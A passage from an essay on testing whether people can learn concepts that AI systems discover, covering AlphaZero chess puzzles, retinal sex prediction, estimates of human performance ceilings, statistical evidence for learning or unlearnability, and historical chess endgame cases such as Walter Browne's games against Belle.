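| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |

The versions agree except on the fourth player. Seven out of 15 is 47%, a gain of 9 percentage points, but the journal version still gives a gain of 6, which would be correct for 7 out of 16. Perhaps the researchers dropped a puzzle and did not update the percentage, but the difference is too small to matter.

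A standard error in the journal version is more doubtful. Schut and colleagues report that players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after the lesson, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is right, since 11 more puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85. But they also report that scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. No set of whole-number changes that fits this description and adds up to 11 has a standard error below about 0.32. This puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, rather than seven. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

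### What else could have raised the scores

The test puzzles were new, so the players could not have remembered the answers. But the study had no untaught group, so the rise could have several causes other than learning the concepts.

The phase 3 puzzles may have been easier. The researchers divided the puzzles between the phases at random, which prevents a systematic bias, but chance could still have put easier puzzles in phase 3. The players solved 37 of their 103 puzzles, 24 of them in phase 3. If the lesson had no effect and each player would have solved the same puzzles in either phase, a random division would have put 24 or more of the solved puzzles in phase 3 only about 2% of the time. So easier puzzles are a possible explanation, but not a very likely one.

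This calculation doesn't account for changes in the players between the phases. Solving 12 more puzzles would hardly have made world-class grandmasters better at chess, but they may have got better at this test, in which the right answer was whatever AlphaZero would play. In phase 1 they couldn't have known how odd its choices would be, and by phase 3 they had seen a dozen or more of them. A player who had learned only to distrust the natural move would probably have scored higher.

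Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less of a problem with such strong players, who routinely look for ideas that aren't obvious. They may be right, but the student network's improvement on random positions suggests that the prototypes can also teach general lessons. The researchers also list overthinking among the factors that may have affected the scores. A player who overthought the first set of puzzles and trusted their instincts more in the last would seem to have learned something even if they hadn't.

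The player with the lowest first score gained the most, and the one with the highest gained the least. A score of 0 out of 12 is probably partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat, so we should expect that player to improve more even if everyone learned equally well. This effect doesn't inflate the average gain, because the researchers did not pick the players for their low scores.

Players may also miss AlphaZero's move for reasons that have little to do with concepts. In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blogger on the chess website Lichess objects that grandmasters may miss these moves because they can't calculate as far ahead as the program. A player might understand that a queen sacrifice could work but be unable to check all the lines in ten minutes.

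Human concepts can serve as a positive control with other learners, but grandmasters already know them. To address this objection, researchers could give grandmasters a mix of AlphaZero's puzzles and puzzles that require equally long calculations but rest on familiar ideas. If the players missed the familiar puzzles as often as AlphaZero's, calculation would be the likely obstacle. If they solved most of the familiar ones, the obstacle would be the unfamiliar ideas. Researchers could also test the teaching method by showing club players four examples, without explanation, of a strategic idea that every grandmaster knows. If the club players can't learn it, four examples are probably too few to teach an even subtler idea.

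### The concepts that players did not learn

The preprint describes one concept that a grandmaster failed to learn, and Schut and colleagues guess that it may be difficult and need more examples. They could have tested this guess by giving the same player another four or eight prototypes and then new puzzles. A higher score would have meant that the first lesson was too short. If the score had not risen, the concept might still have been learnable through another method, such as an explanation in words.

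The researchers also didn't tell the players which puzzles belonged together. Unless the order gave it away, a player with 12 puzzles and three concepts had to work out the groups as well as the concepts, which the student network was not asked to do. There are 5,775 ways to divide 12 puzzles into three groups of four. Schut and colleagues concede that even for a concept they discuss in detail, it may not be immediately clear what its examples have in common. Labelling the puzzles "A", "B" and "C" would be easy and would show whether grouping was the difficulty.

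But the apparent failures to learn may be random variation. With only four puzzles before the lesson and four after it, a score often fails to rise even when the player has learned something. Across all concepts, the players solved 25% of the puzzles in phase 1 and 47% in phase 3. If their chance of solving a puzzle had risen by exactly this much for every concept, the score would still have stayed the same or fallen for 38% of the concepts, or about five of the 13. It actually stayed the same or fell for five.

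The same arithmetic weakens the evidence from the successes. If the lesson had taught nothing, scores would still have risen on four or five concepts by luck. Schut and colleagues take the eight increases as a sign that people could learn most of the concepts. They may be right, but the data cannot show which ones. In one of their examples, a player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. Someone with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle would solve none of four about a third of the time, and two or more about a quarter of the time.

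### Why the study was so small

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one. They wanted players at the frontier of human knowledge, because weaker players might think a concept is new when grandmasters have known it for decades. Top players are few and have little time, and every puzzle takes serious work, so the researchers had good reason to keep the experiment small. They also couldn't know in advance which concepts people could learn, so they gave each player a different set to try more of them.

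The drawback was that no two players studied the same concept, so nobody can tell whether a low score is due to the player or the concept. Outsiders can't check the scoring either, because the researchers are withholding individual answers to protect the players' privacy.

The AlphaZero study could have compared taught with untaught concepts without recruiting more players. Two players could each attempt puzzles on the same four concepts, A to D. In phase 2, one would see AlphaZero's solutions for A and B only, and the other for C and D only. Both would then be tested on new puzzles for all four. Practice, priming and a better mood should raise a player's scores on taught and untaught concepts alike, and easier test puzzles would help both players. So only learning specific to a concept should make scores improve more on the taught concepts.

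With four players, this design would cover eight concepts instead of 13, and nobody would have to solve more puzzles than the fourth grandmaster did. The study would still be small and might well miss a modest effect. But if scores rose as much on the untaught concepts as on the taught ones, the researchers would have reason to think the players had mostly learned what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play.

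## Estimating the best score a human could reach

Even a well-controlled experiment doesn't show how much more people could have learned. After the lesson on retinas, ophthalmologists picked the male eye in 65.9% of pairs. If nobody could get above 68% with those photographs, the lesson was almost as good as it could be, but if people could reach 97%, the ophthalmologists had yet to learn most of what they could. To tell these cases apart, we need an estimate of the *ceiling*, the best score a human could reach on that test with the same information.

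With a ceiling, we can calculate how much of the possible improvement the learners achieved:

share of attainable gain = (score after teaching − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

The share is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone at the ceiling. It also credits learners with anything they knew before the lesson, but the ophthalmologists started at about 52%, close to chance.

Delavari and colleagues' own network had an AUC of 0.728 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital, so it should pick the male eye in 72.8% of random pairs. If that is the ceiling, the ophthalmologists' share was

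(65.9 − 50) / (72.8 − 50) ≈ 70%

But a much better network already existed. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, had reported an AUC of 0.97 for the same task. With that as the ceiling, the share is

(65.9 − 50) / (97 − 50) ≈ 34%

Both figures are approximate, because the two teams tested their networks on different sets of photographs, and the people may have seen a third set.

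### A network's score as the ceiling

The simplest estimate is the model's accuracy on the same items that people saw. This estimate is too low if the model has missed something that people could use. Delavari and colleagues trained on few photographs compared with two other teams. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, used software that lets doctors train a network without writing code. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used routine photographs from a Swiss eye clinic.

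| Network | Training photographs | AUC | Share of attainable gain for a score of 65.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 | 0.728 | 70% |
| Munk and colleagues | 102,720 | 0.80 | 53% |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 | 37% |
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 | 34% |

Even the 70% is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.728 runs from 0.667 to 0.789, which puts the share between 55% and 95%. If we instead use the network's AUC on photographs from its other source, 0.658, the ophthalmologists' share would be 101%, so that AUC can't be the best score a human could reach. The non-experts also scored 80.2% during practice, when they received feedback, which is better than the network's AUC would predict for those pairs.

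A model's score overestimates the best score a human could reach if the model uses information that people cannot see. Korot and colleagues tested their network on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected because the image was poor or important structures weren't clearly visible. It still identified the person's sex correctly 77% of the time, and the researchers suggest that it was detecting variations in brightness too subtle for people to see. But Munk and colleagues' network was right on only 25 of 54 photographs in which neither the optic disc nor the centre of the retina was visible, so some of Korot and colleagues' rejected photographs may have shown enough for a person to use. Testing taught people on such photographs would help to settle the question, but nobody seems to have done this.

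The model's accuracy doesn't help estimate the best score a human could reach when the model's own output defines the right answer. In the chess study, AlphaZero would score 100% by definition, but that isn't a realistic target for a grandmaster.

The ceiling also depends on the photographs. When Korot and colleagues tested their network on patients of a London eye hospital, it correctly classified 85.4% of those without disease at the centre of the retina and 69.4% of those with it. Under the usual normal-curve assumptions, this corresponds to about 93% and 76% on pairs. Someone who scored 65.9% on both kinds of pairs would have achieved 37% of the attainable gain over chance for patients without the disease and 60% for patients with it.

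For a fair comparison, Delavari and colleagues would need to run a network as strong as Poplin and colleagues' on exactly the pairs that people judged, at the size and resolution that people saw. They would then check whether it gave the male eye in each pair the higher male score. The network's training data could not include any of these patients. Poplin and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.97 on two quite different groups of patients, one mostly white and British, the other mostly Hispanic and diabetic, so a strong network would probably also do well on the Vancouver photographs. But both groups came from the same sources as the training photographs, and the accuracy of Korot and colleagues' network fell by about eight percentage points at a new hospital.

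### The ideal observer

We can never be sure that a trained network has used all the useful information in a stimulus. An *ideal observer* is a theoretical machine that makes the best possible use of that information, so by definition nothing can beat it on average. Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, stresses that an ideal observer describes the physical limits on people's performance, not how they actually perform. It remains correct even when people do far worse.

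Researchers usually compare people with an ideal observer by calculating *efficiency*:

efficiency = (d′ human / d′ ideal)²

Suppose a person gets 76% right in a forced choice and the ideal observer gets 92%. Their d′ values are about 1 and 2, so the person's efficiency is (1/2)² = 25%. We square the ratio because the ideal observer's d′ grows with √n when an item contains n independent and equally useful clues. Someone with an efficiency of 25% therefore does as well as an ideal observer that gets only a quarter of the clues. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* treats efficiency as the fraction of the relevant information that a person uses.

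Efficiency and share of attainable gain can differ widely. The person in the example has achieved 62% of the attainable gain. In the retina study, the ophthalmologists' efficiency relative to the two networks would be 46% and 5%, while their shares of the attainable gain were 70% and 34%. An ideal observer would do at least as well as either network on the same photographs, so the ophthalmologists' true efficiency could be no higher than these figures. Low efficiency doesn't necessarily mean the teaching was bad. According to *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics*, human efficiency in perceptual decisions reaches about 50% at most.

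To calculate an ideal observer's score, researchers have to know how often every possible item occurs in each category. They know this for artificial stimuli such as the coloured figures, because they wrote the program that draws them. In the version where the colour of one segment always revealed the category, the ideal score is 100%. Efficiency is useless there, because a perfect score has an infinite d′. Nobody has this information for retinas. Researchers can train a network to approximate the ideal observer, but that network may also have missed something.

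Where the best possible score can be calculated, people and the ideal observer should be tested on the same items. In *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance*, for example, each participant judged the speed of thousands of short clips of natural scenes, drawn at random from those used to evaluate the ideal observer, and never saw the same clip twice.

The unrestricted ideal observer overestimates the best score a person could reach, often by a lot. Kupers, Carrasco and Winawer (2019) note in *Modeling visual performance differences 'around' the visual field* that ideal observers working from the signals of the eye's light-sensitive cells typically outperform people by a factor of 10 to 100.

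### Adding human limits

We can estimate the human ceiling more closely by giving the ideal observer some human limits. Geisler places it after successive stages of the visual system, so that it receives only what the earlier stages let through. If it does well with the light entering the eye but badly with the signals from the light-sensitive cells, the eye has lost the information, and no lesson can restore it, though a better display might preserve more of it. For example, enlarging a picture adds no information, so it doesn't help an unrestricted ideal observer, but it may let more of the detail survive the eye's blur.

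Kupers and colleagues simulated much of this process for a task in which people say which way a striped pattern tilts. Their program followed the light from the screen through the eye's optics to the light-sensitive cells, and included the small eye movements people make while trying to hold their gaze still. A simple classifier then learned the two categories from 200 simulated trials of each. It needed a contrast of about 2–4% to do the task, similar to what people need.

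In a version of the task without eye movements, an ideal observer that knew both patterns in advance needed about a tenth of the contrast that the classifier needed, because the classifier had to learn the patterns. This matters for teaching experiments, where learners also start without knowing the categories. The classifier improved a little with four times as many trials, and related work suggests that it might need thousands or even millions of trials to match the ideal observer.

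The researchers acknowledge that the match with human scores depended on their choices. They converted the signals into a form that shows which stripe widths and tilts are present before giving them to the classifier. In a pilot simulation without this step, the classifier performed near chance. A researcher who took that result as the human ceiling would have wrongly concluded that people can't do something they do easily.

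Another option is to restrict the observer to the information in the teaching set, which makes it an ideal learner. In *Temporal context and conditional associative learning*, people used feedback to learn which response went with each of several objects. An ideal learner would at first have gained an average of 0.5 bits of information each time an object appeared. People gained 0.07 to 0.1 bits, a seventh to a fifth as much. An ideal learner's score after a lesson is therefore likely to be higher than people could reach.

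Limits on memory are harder to model because psychologists disagree about what they are. In Vong and colleagues' amoeba experiment, people averaged 63% when each leg indicated the right one of two species 70% of the time. Suppose an amoeba has 16 legs and an observer knows what each one means, but can combine only some of them:

| Legs the observer can combine | Ceiling | Share of attainable gain for a score of 63% |
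|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 65% |
| 4 | 78% | 46% |
| 7 | 87% | 35% |
| 16 | 95% | 29% |

The rows for four and seven legs match the usual estimates of working memory, but some researchers doubt there is a fixed limit. In *Little Support for Discrete Item Limits in Visual Working Memory*, Oberauer (2022) ran four experiments to check earlier evidence that people retain nothing about items beyond the first three or four. None reproduced it, and Oberauer suggests that some people choose to guess on hard trials even though they remember something. In *Keeping it real*, Kristjánsson and Draschkow (2021) argue that people may have a higher capacity in more natural tasks than in standard laboratory tasks. If the assumed limit is too strict, the ceiling will be too low and the lesson will look better than it was.

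### Unreliable labels

Errors in the answer key can also limit scores. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, someone who always gives the true answer will score 90%, and someone with a true accuracy of 80% will score 74%. Such errors hardly matter in the retina studies, because hospitals and research databases record patients' sex. Korot and colleagues found only one photograph out of 1,287 where the recorded sex differed from the genetic one. The network had predicted the genetic sex, which counted as a mistake.

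When the labels come from human judgement, researchers can use disagreements to estimate the best possible score. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) gives a simple method. If 70% of qualified people would call a scan diseased, the best available answer is "diseased", and it will be wrong 30% of the time. Averaging this minimum error over all items gives the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve:

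Bayes error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

Here p is the probability that an item belongs to the category, given everything the item shows.

Researchers estimate p from a limited number of labels, which makes the ceiling too high on average. With one label per item, the estimate of p is always 0 or 1, so the estimated error is zero. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that this bias shrinks quickly with more labels per item when most items are clear-cut. For a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each, which they divided into two categories, the bias is less than 0.3 percentage points.

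The ceiling for these photographs was still wrong, this time because it was too low. A network had an error rate of 0.05%, lower than the supposed minimum. Ushio and colleagues explain that the original labels in effect described full-size pictures, whereas the people whose disagreements went into the estimate had seen them shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The estimate included their difficulty with tiny pictures. A ceiling based on disagreement therefore applies only to the viewing conditions of the people who disagreed.

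Some tasks have no outside record of the truth, so researchers compare each person's ratings with other people's. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the correlation between two raters of spoken fluency was about 0.39 on average, but a single rater's correlation with the average of 80 raters was about 0.62. The first figure is lower because both raters make errors, while averaging 80 raters cancels out most of their errors. For the same reason, *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows, agreement between two human raters generally underestimates the best possible agreement with their average. A perfect scorer could reach a correlation of about 0.99 with the average of 80, but that overestimates what one person could reach.

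### What people's own answers reveal

Showing the same items twice reveals how consistent people are, and this also limits their scores. If someone gives their usual answer to each two-choice item with probability c, they will repeat themselves on a share a = c² + (1 − c)² of the items. Solving for c gives

c = [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

Someone who repeats 68% of their answers gives their usual answer 80% of the time (c = 80%). Even if their usual answer were always right, random variation would limit their score to about 80%. If they are more consistent on some items than on others, the limit is lower.

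This estimate overstates how well the person can do now, because it assumes that their usual answers are all correct. It may understate what they could achieve with practice or a longer look. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* found that radiologists often changed their answers when they had only a first impression. In their usual work, they agree strongly with their own earlier judgements.

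The best individual's score seems to be a more direct estimate, since it shows what at least one person can do. It tends to underestimate what people could do with better teaching, but luck also inflates the top score in a group. If all 26 ophthalmologists had a true accuracy of 66%, we would expect the top score on 100 pairs to be about 75%. Researchers should therefore choose the best performer using one set of items and estimate the ceiling from that person's score on another set.

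Pooling people's answers removes much of the random error. If five people each have an independent 66% chance of being right, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, and with 25 people, about 95% of the time. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) applied voting rules to radiologists' independent judgements of mammograms, and the group did better than the best single radiologist.

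Pooled answers can also reveal information that hardly shows in individual scores. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* included 40 mammograms from women who later developed cancer but had no visible signs of it yet. The median radiologist distinguished these from normal mammograms with an AUC of 0.555, but averaging the two best readers' ratings gave an AUC of 0.71. That figure may be somewhat inflated, since these two were chosen for their high scores.

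Majority voting reduces people's random errors but doesn't remove mistakes that most of them share. A pooled score therefore tends to overestimate what one person could achieve in a single look and underestimate how much information people could see. Delavari and colleagues could pool their ophthalmologists' answers without running another experiment if everyone saw the same pairs. If the majority were right on 90% of the pairs, the photographs would contain much more visible information than any one doctor was using reliably. If the majority were right on only about 66%, most of the doctors were probably making the same mistakes, perhaps because the lesson had taught them an incomplete rule.

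### When earlier teaching was poor

Ceilings based on people's scores all assume that those people had learned the task well. The chick study shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. If Biederman and Shiffrar had used the professionals' 72% as the ceiling, the novices who scored 84% after a minute's reading would have achieved 155% of the attainable gain. For a new machine concept, there may be no experienced people, and the best learner so far may have been taught badly.

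An ideal observer restricted by human eyesight and memory avoids this problem because its score doesn't depend on how anyone was taught. But the score does vary with the assumed limits, as the simulated eye and the amoeba's legs show. To reduce the risk of relying on the wrong limits, researchers can calculate the ceiling for several plausible ones and report the whole range of shares. They can also check the limits against people's scores. If even one person reliably beats the restricted observer on new items, at least one limit is too strict.

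## Why a failure proves less than a success

One person who reliably exceeds a supposed limit on human performance disproves it, but no number of people who stay below it can prove it, because someone else, or the same person after another lesson, could exceed it. The same is true of a claim that people can't learn a concept.

"People can learn this" means that at least one person can learn the concept by at least one method, within the stated limits of time and aids. "People cannot learn this" means that everyone would fail with every method that those limits allow. With p for a person and m for a method:

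- can: at least one pair (p, m) leads to learning
- cannot: no pair (p, m) leads to learning

One sound success proves that people can learn the concept, but a failure rules out only one pair of person and teaching method. An experiment that teaches 25 people by one method and 25 by another tests 50 of the 100 possible pairs. It can't easily test the other 50, because what people learned in the first lesson would affect how they did in the second.

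Other claims don't have this imbalance. A good experiment can refute the claim that a particular lesson raises novices' average score by ten points as easily as support it. A single success may have little practical value. If one gifted doctor learned to sort scans after a thousand hours of practice, that would show people can learn the concept, but no hospital would build a training course on it.

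### A worked example

Failures still count for something, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose a researcher considers three explanations before an experiment and gives each a prior probability. The researcher multiplies each prior by the chance of the observed result under that explanation, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The numbers here are invented:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of failure | After a failure | After a success |
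|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable within the stated limits | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Learnable but badly taught | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Learnable and well taught | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.86 |

For a failure, the products are 0.19, 0.36 and 0.08, which add up to 0.63, so the new probability of "unlearnable" is 0.19 / 0.63 = 0.30. The failure multiplies the odds of "unlearnable" by 1.7, while a success divides them by nine.

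A failure is weak evidence that a concept is unlearnable, because bad teaching leads to failure almost as reliably as an unlearnable concept does. Success is rare in either case, so when people do learn the concept, that clearly indicates that it is learnable and the lesson was good.

A positive control helps separate bad teaching from the other explanations. Suppose learners pass the control with probability 0.2 if the teaching is bad, and 0.9 if the teaching is good or the concept is unlearnable. If they fail on the machine concept but pass the control, the probability that the concept is unlearnable rises from 0.30 to 0.54.

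That is barely better than a coin toss, and it depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | "Unlearnable" after a failure | After a failure and a passed control |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Prior for "unlearnable" is 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Prior for "unlearnable" is 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Badly taught learners pass the control 80% of the time | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Well-taught learners fail on the concept 75% of the time | 0.22 | 0.33 |
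| Half of unlearnable concepts are also badly taught | 0.30 | 0.42 |

(Where the prior changes, the two other explanations share the rest equally.)

Two researchers who start with priors of 0.05 and 0.50 will still disagree after seeing the same results. But they can agree on how strong the evidence is, and anyone with a different prior can redo the calculation. A control that badly taught learners usually pass is almost useless for ruling out poor teaching.

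The last row corrects a flaw in the original numbers. They give an unlearnable concept a 0.9 chance of coming with a passed control, which in effect assumes that the teaching was sound, but a concept can be both unlearnable and badly taught. The flaw matters even more if learners fail the control. The original numbers would then lower the probability of "unlearnable" to 0.06, as if a broken procedure were evidence that people could learn the concept. The corrected numbers put it at 0.22, which makes more sense because it is close to the starting value of 0.20.

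### Small gains and small tests

The example assumed that well-taught learners fail only 20% of the time. Many experiments miss real learning far more often than that.

Suppose a lesson raises someone's true accuracy on two-choice questions from 50% to 55%, and they then answer 100 questions. A one-sided significance test at the usual 5% level requires at least 59 right answers, which someone who guesses will get only 4.4% of the time. The learner will get at least 59 right about 24% of the time. The other 76% of the time, the researcher will find no significant learning even though the person has learned something.

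A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real effect. The test would need about 620 questions to detect this learner's gain 80% of the time.

Testing more people also increases power if everyone has learned a little. It may not help if a few people have learned a lot. Imagine that nine people out of ten guess and the tenth learns the concept perfectly. The expected group average is

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%

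Researchers often analyse such scores with a t-test, which divides the average gain by its standard error, estimated from how much people's scores differ. One perfect score raises the average by five points, but it also raises the standard error to about five points. The ratio is therefore about 1, and with ten people it has to exceed 1.8 to be significant. The researcher would report that the group had not learned, although one member got 100 out of 100, which a guesser would do about once in 10³⁰ tests.

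Pooling all 1,000 answers would give a significant result, since 550 right answers is about three standard deviations above what guessing would produce. But the total would be the same whether one person learned the concept perfectly and the other nine guessed, or all ten improved to 55%.

### Looking at each person

If only some people may have learned the concept, researchers should also test each person's score separately and allow for the number of people tested. If ten people guess on 100 questions each, there is a 36% chance that at least one will get 59 or more right. Raising the pass mark to 64 lowers this chance to about 3%, but someone with a true accuracy of 60% will then fail about three quarters of the time.

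A retest avoids much of this trade-off. Researchers can use a lenient pass mark and give everyone who reaches it another 100 questions. Lucky guessers will mostly fall back to around 50%, while people who have learned the concept will keep their scores.

Even if nobody learns, some people outside the experiment may be able to. When all n people in a random sample fail, the share of the population that could have succeeded may still be as high as

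1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the 95% confidence level. This is 26% for ten people and 3% for a hundred. The formula assumes that the test would catch everyone who had learned. If it would catch only half of them, the share could be about twice as high.

### Evidence that there was no useful gain

An ordinary significance test can't support the claim that people learned nothing. Researchers can instead use an *equivalence test* to support the weaker claim that any gain was too small to matter. They decide in advance on the smallest gain that would matter, then check whether the data rule out a gain that large.

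The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one for a gain and one for a loss. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the chosen margin. Suppose the margin is five percentage points either side of chance. If one person gets 50 out of 100 right, the interval runs from about 42% to 58%, so a gain large enough to matter is still possible. If 20 people answer 100 questions each, average 50.5%, and their scores vary no more than guessers' scores would, the interval runs from about 48.7% to 52.3%. The researchers can conclude that the average gain was too small to matter.

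An equivalence test can show only that people's average accuracy is close to chance. If one person in 20 had a true accuracy of 90% and the others guessed at 50%, the average would rise by only two points. Researchers therefore also need to check each person's score.

Another option is a *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose someone gets 52 out of 100 right. How strongly this favours guessing depends on the alternative:

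| Alternative to guessing | Bayes factor in favour of guessing |
|---|---|
| True accuracy of 55% | 1.1 |
| Any accuracy from 50% to 100%, all equally likely | 5.7 |
| True accuracy of 75% | About 200,000 |

The score is overwhelming evidence against a large gain but practically no evidence against a small one. The vague alternative does badly because it spreads most of its probability over accuracies well above 55%, which the score makes unlikely. A researcher who reported only the 5.7 could lead readers to think the data were evidence against any learning at all. So before collecting data, researchers should say how large a gain they would expect if the lesson worked.

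### Successes that prove too little

A success refutes "people cannot learn this" only if people learned the concept itself rather than a shortcut, such as the tint of one clinic's camera. In the worked example, suppose a shortcut lets people pass 30% of the time even when the concept is unlearnable or badly taught. A success then lowers the probability that the concept is unlearnable from 0.20 to only 0.12, instead of 0.03.

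Researchers who suspect that people are using a shortcut can include test items on which the shortcut and the concept give different answers. If the two agree on 80% of the items, someone who relies entirely on the shortcut will score 80% overall but 0% on the items where they differ. Someone who has learned the concept will do well on both kinds of item.

If a learner already knew the concept before the lesson, their high score isn't evidence that the lesson worked. It does show that people can learn the concept, since this person must have picked it up somewhere. The experienced readers of machine-written text, for example, had learned to recognise it without any lessons from the researchers.

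Preselecting concepts for teachability, as researchers did with AlphaZero's, limits how far a success generalises, but the success is still real.

Researchers who select concepts after seeing people's scores can mistake chance for learning. If they teach 20 unlearnable concepts and test each at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have been learned. They need to repeat the experiment on that concept with new test items before counting it as a success.

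People can also succeed because the test is easier than the task they are supposed to have mastered. This happened to generations of chess players who thought they knew how to win with a queen against a rook.

### Walter Browne's two games

In 1978 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, calculated the best play for every chess position with a king and queen against a king and rook. The side with the queen can nearly always win, and when it can, it needs at most 31 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate. A program playing the rook's side can look up its moves in a database of these results and delay losing for as long as the rules of chess allow.

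ChessBase's *How God plays chess* recalls how top players at a tournament in New Jersey called this ending easy, then failed again and again to win it against the computer's defence. Their confidence came from playing people. *Mark Rubery Chess* explains that when the win looks easy in tournaments, it is usually because the defender doesn't know how to make it difficult.

The best known of these players was the American grandmaster Walter Browne. ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* says he lost a $100 bet against Thompson's database in the 1980s. Haworth's *Reference fallible endgame play* (2003) gives the moves of two games between Browne and Belle, a chess machine Thompson built, and dates both to December 1978.

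In each game Browne had the queen and started from a position where perfect play wins in 31 moves. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and there were no pawns on the board. Browne could therefore waste 19 moves and still win.

In the first game, on 19 December, he had wasted 20 moves by move 33 and could no longer win against perfect defence. The game ended in a draw after move 45, when he had wasted 27 moves and still needed another 13.

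Browne then prepared intensively, with help from the computer's analysis of the first game. On 30 December he played again from a different starting position and captured the rook on move 50, having wasted 19 moves.

Browne's win showed that a human could win this ending against perfect defence within 50 moves. Eleven days earlier, a grandmaster had failed in the first game, and according to ChessBase other top players had failed too, so someone might have concluded that no human could do it. Measured by the length of the win, Browne's starting position was as hard as any in this ending, so an easier test can't explain his success.

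### Did Browne learn from the computer?

The win is much weaker evidence that the preparation made Browne better. One draw and one win could easily come from a player whose skill hadn't changed, especially since he won the second game with no moves to spare.

Haworth estimated Browne's skill from his individual moves, which provide far more information than the two results. The method uses a range of imaginary players who choose their moves partly at random. Their preference for a move is proportional to

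d^(−c)

where d is the number of moves that White would still need after it, and c is the player's skill. A player with c = 0 chooses completely at random, and higher values of c mean better play. At c = 20, a move that leaves 20 moves to go is about 2.7 times as likely as one that leaves 21.

Haworth first treated every whole number from 0 to 50 as an equally likely value of c for Browne, then applied Bayes' rule after each of Browne's moves. He assumed that Browne would never make a move that threw away the win altogether. In both games the estimate rose during the first 14 moves, when Browne played almost perfectly, and dropped sharply when he began to waste moves. The final estimates were similar, although one game was a draw and the other a win.

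This doesn't prove that Browne learned nothing. The imaginary players choose each move without regard to the previous ones, so the model can't represent a player following a plan he has studied. Browne wasted eight fewer moves in the first 45 moves of the second game than he had in the first. Haworth also notes that Browne made progress at two stages where he had got stuck before. But two games are too few to tell whether this was learning or luck.

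Belle's choices may have helped Browne too. When several defences would last equally long, the machine apparently picked one at random. Haworth found four such choices before the decisive phase of the second game. Only one of Belle's four picks was the best against a player of Browne's estimated skill. The model estimates that better choices would have been worth only about a quarter of a move, but Haworth thinks they might have been enough for a second draw.

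There are now better lessons for this ending than a computer's raw analysis. The English grandmaster John Nunn divides it into four phases by how far the defender has been driven back. In the most troublesome phase, the defender keeps the rook on the third rank from the edge of the board, and White has to make a surprising move, such as withdrawing the queen from a square where it seems to dominate. Nunn thinks players need to know this method beforehand, but two model positions are enough to teach it. Although people can learn the ending, not every expert has, since grandmasters still sometimes fail to win it in real games.

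### Two bishops against a knight

Donald Michie, who had proposed that a machine should be able to teach people what it has learned, looked for subjects that experts could not master unaided. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988), a report for the US Army, calls such subjects "ultra-complex domains". The plan was for machines to find useful concepts in these domains and then teach those concepts to human experts.

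One candidate was the ending with a king and two bishops against a king and knight. According to EG, a magazine about chess endings, every authority since 1851 had accepted that White could not win against one defensive position. But Thompson's database showed that the bishops can win, though it may take more than 60 moves.

The old chess verdict rested on the same kind of reasoning as many claims that a concept is unlearnable. Good players had looked for a win and found none, so they concluded there wasn't one. More than a century of agreement added little evidence, because most later authorities had probably relied on the earlier ones instead of searching independently.

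People could find some order in the new results. Thompson supplied solutions that listed all the equally good moves at every step, and EG worked out a five-phase pattern from ten of these solutions. Such a pattern gives a player something to aim for, whereas nobody could memorise the database itself.

John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending and then took a test on it. They report that he could not master all of it but achieved "at least partial mastery".

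Roycroft's failure to master the whole ending is better evidence of a human limit than a beginner's failure would be, because he had background knowledge and interest. But it is still evidence from only one person.

But his partial mastery shows that people can learn at least some of the ending. Michie and Hayes-Michie responded by moving on to an ending they considered even less accessible, two bishops against a queen. If they wanted an ending beyond unaided experts, one scholar's partial success was enough to make the old one less suitable.

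The two chess cases also show how much the result depends on the pass mark. Browne succeeded because he only had to win within 50 moves. If he had needed to play perfectly, he would have failed both games. "Mastering the entire domain" is an even higher standard, since it covers every position, not just one starting point. A researcher who sets the standard after seeing the results can count the same performance as a success or a failure.

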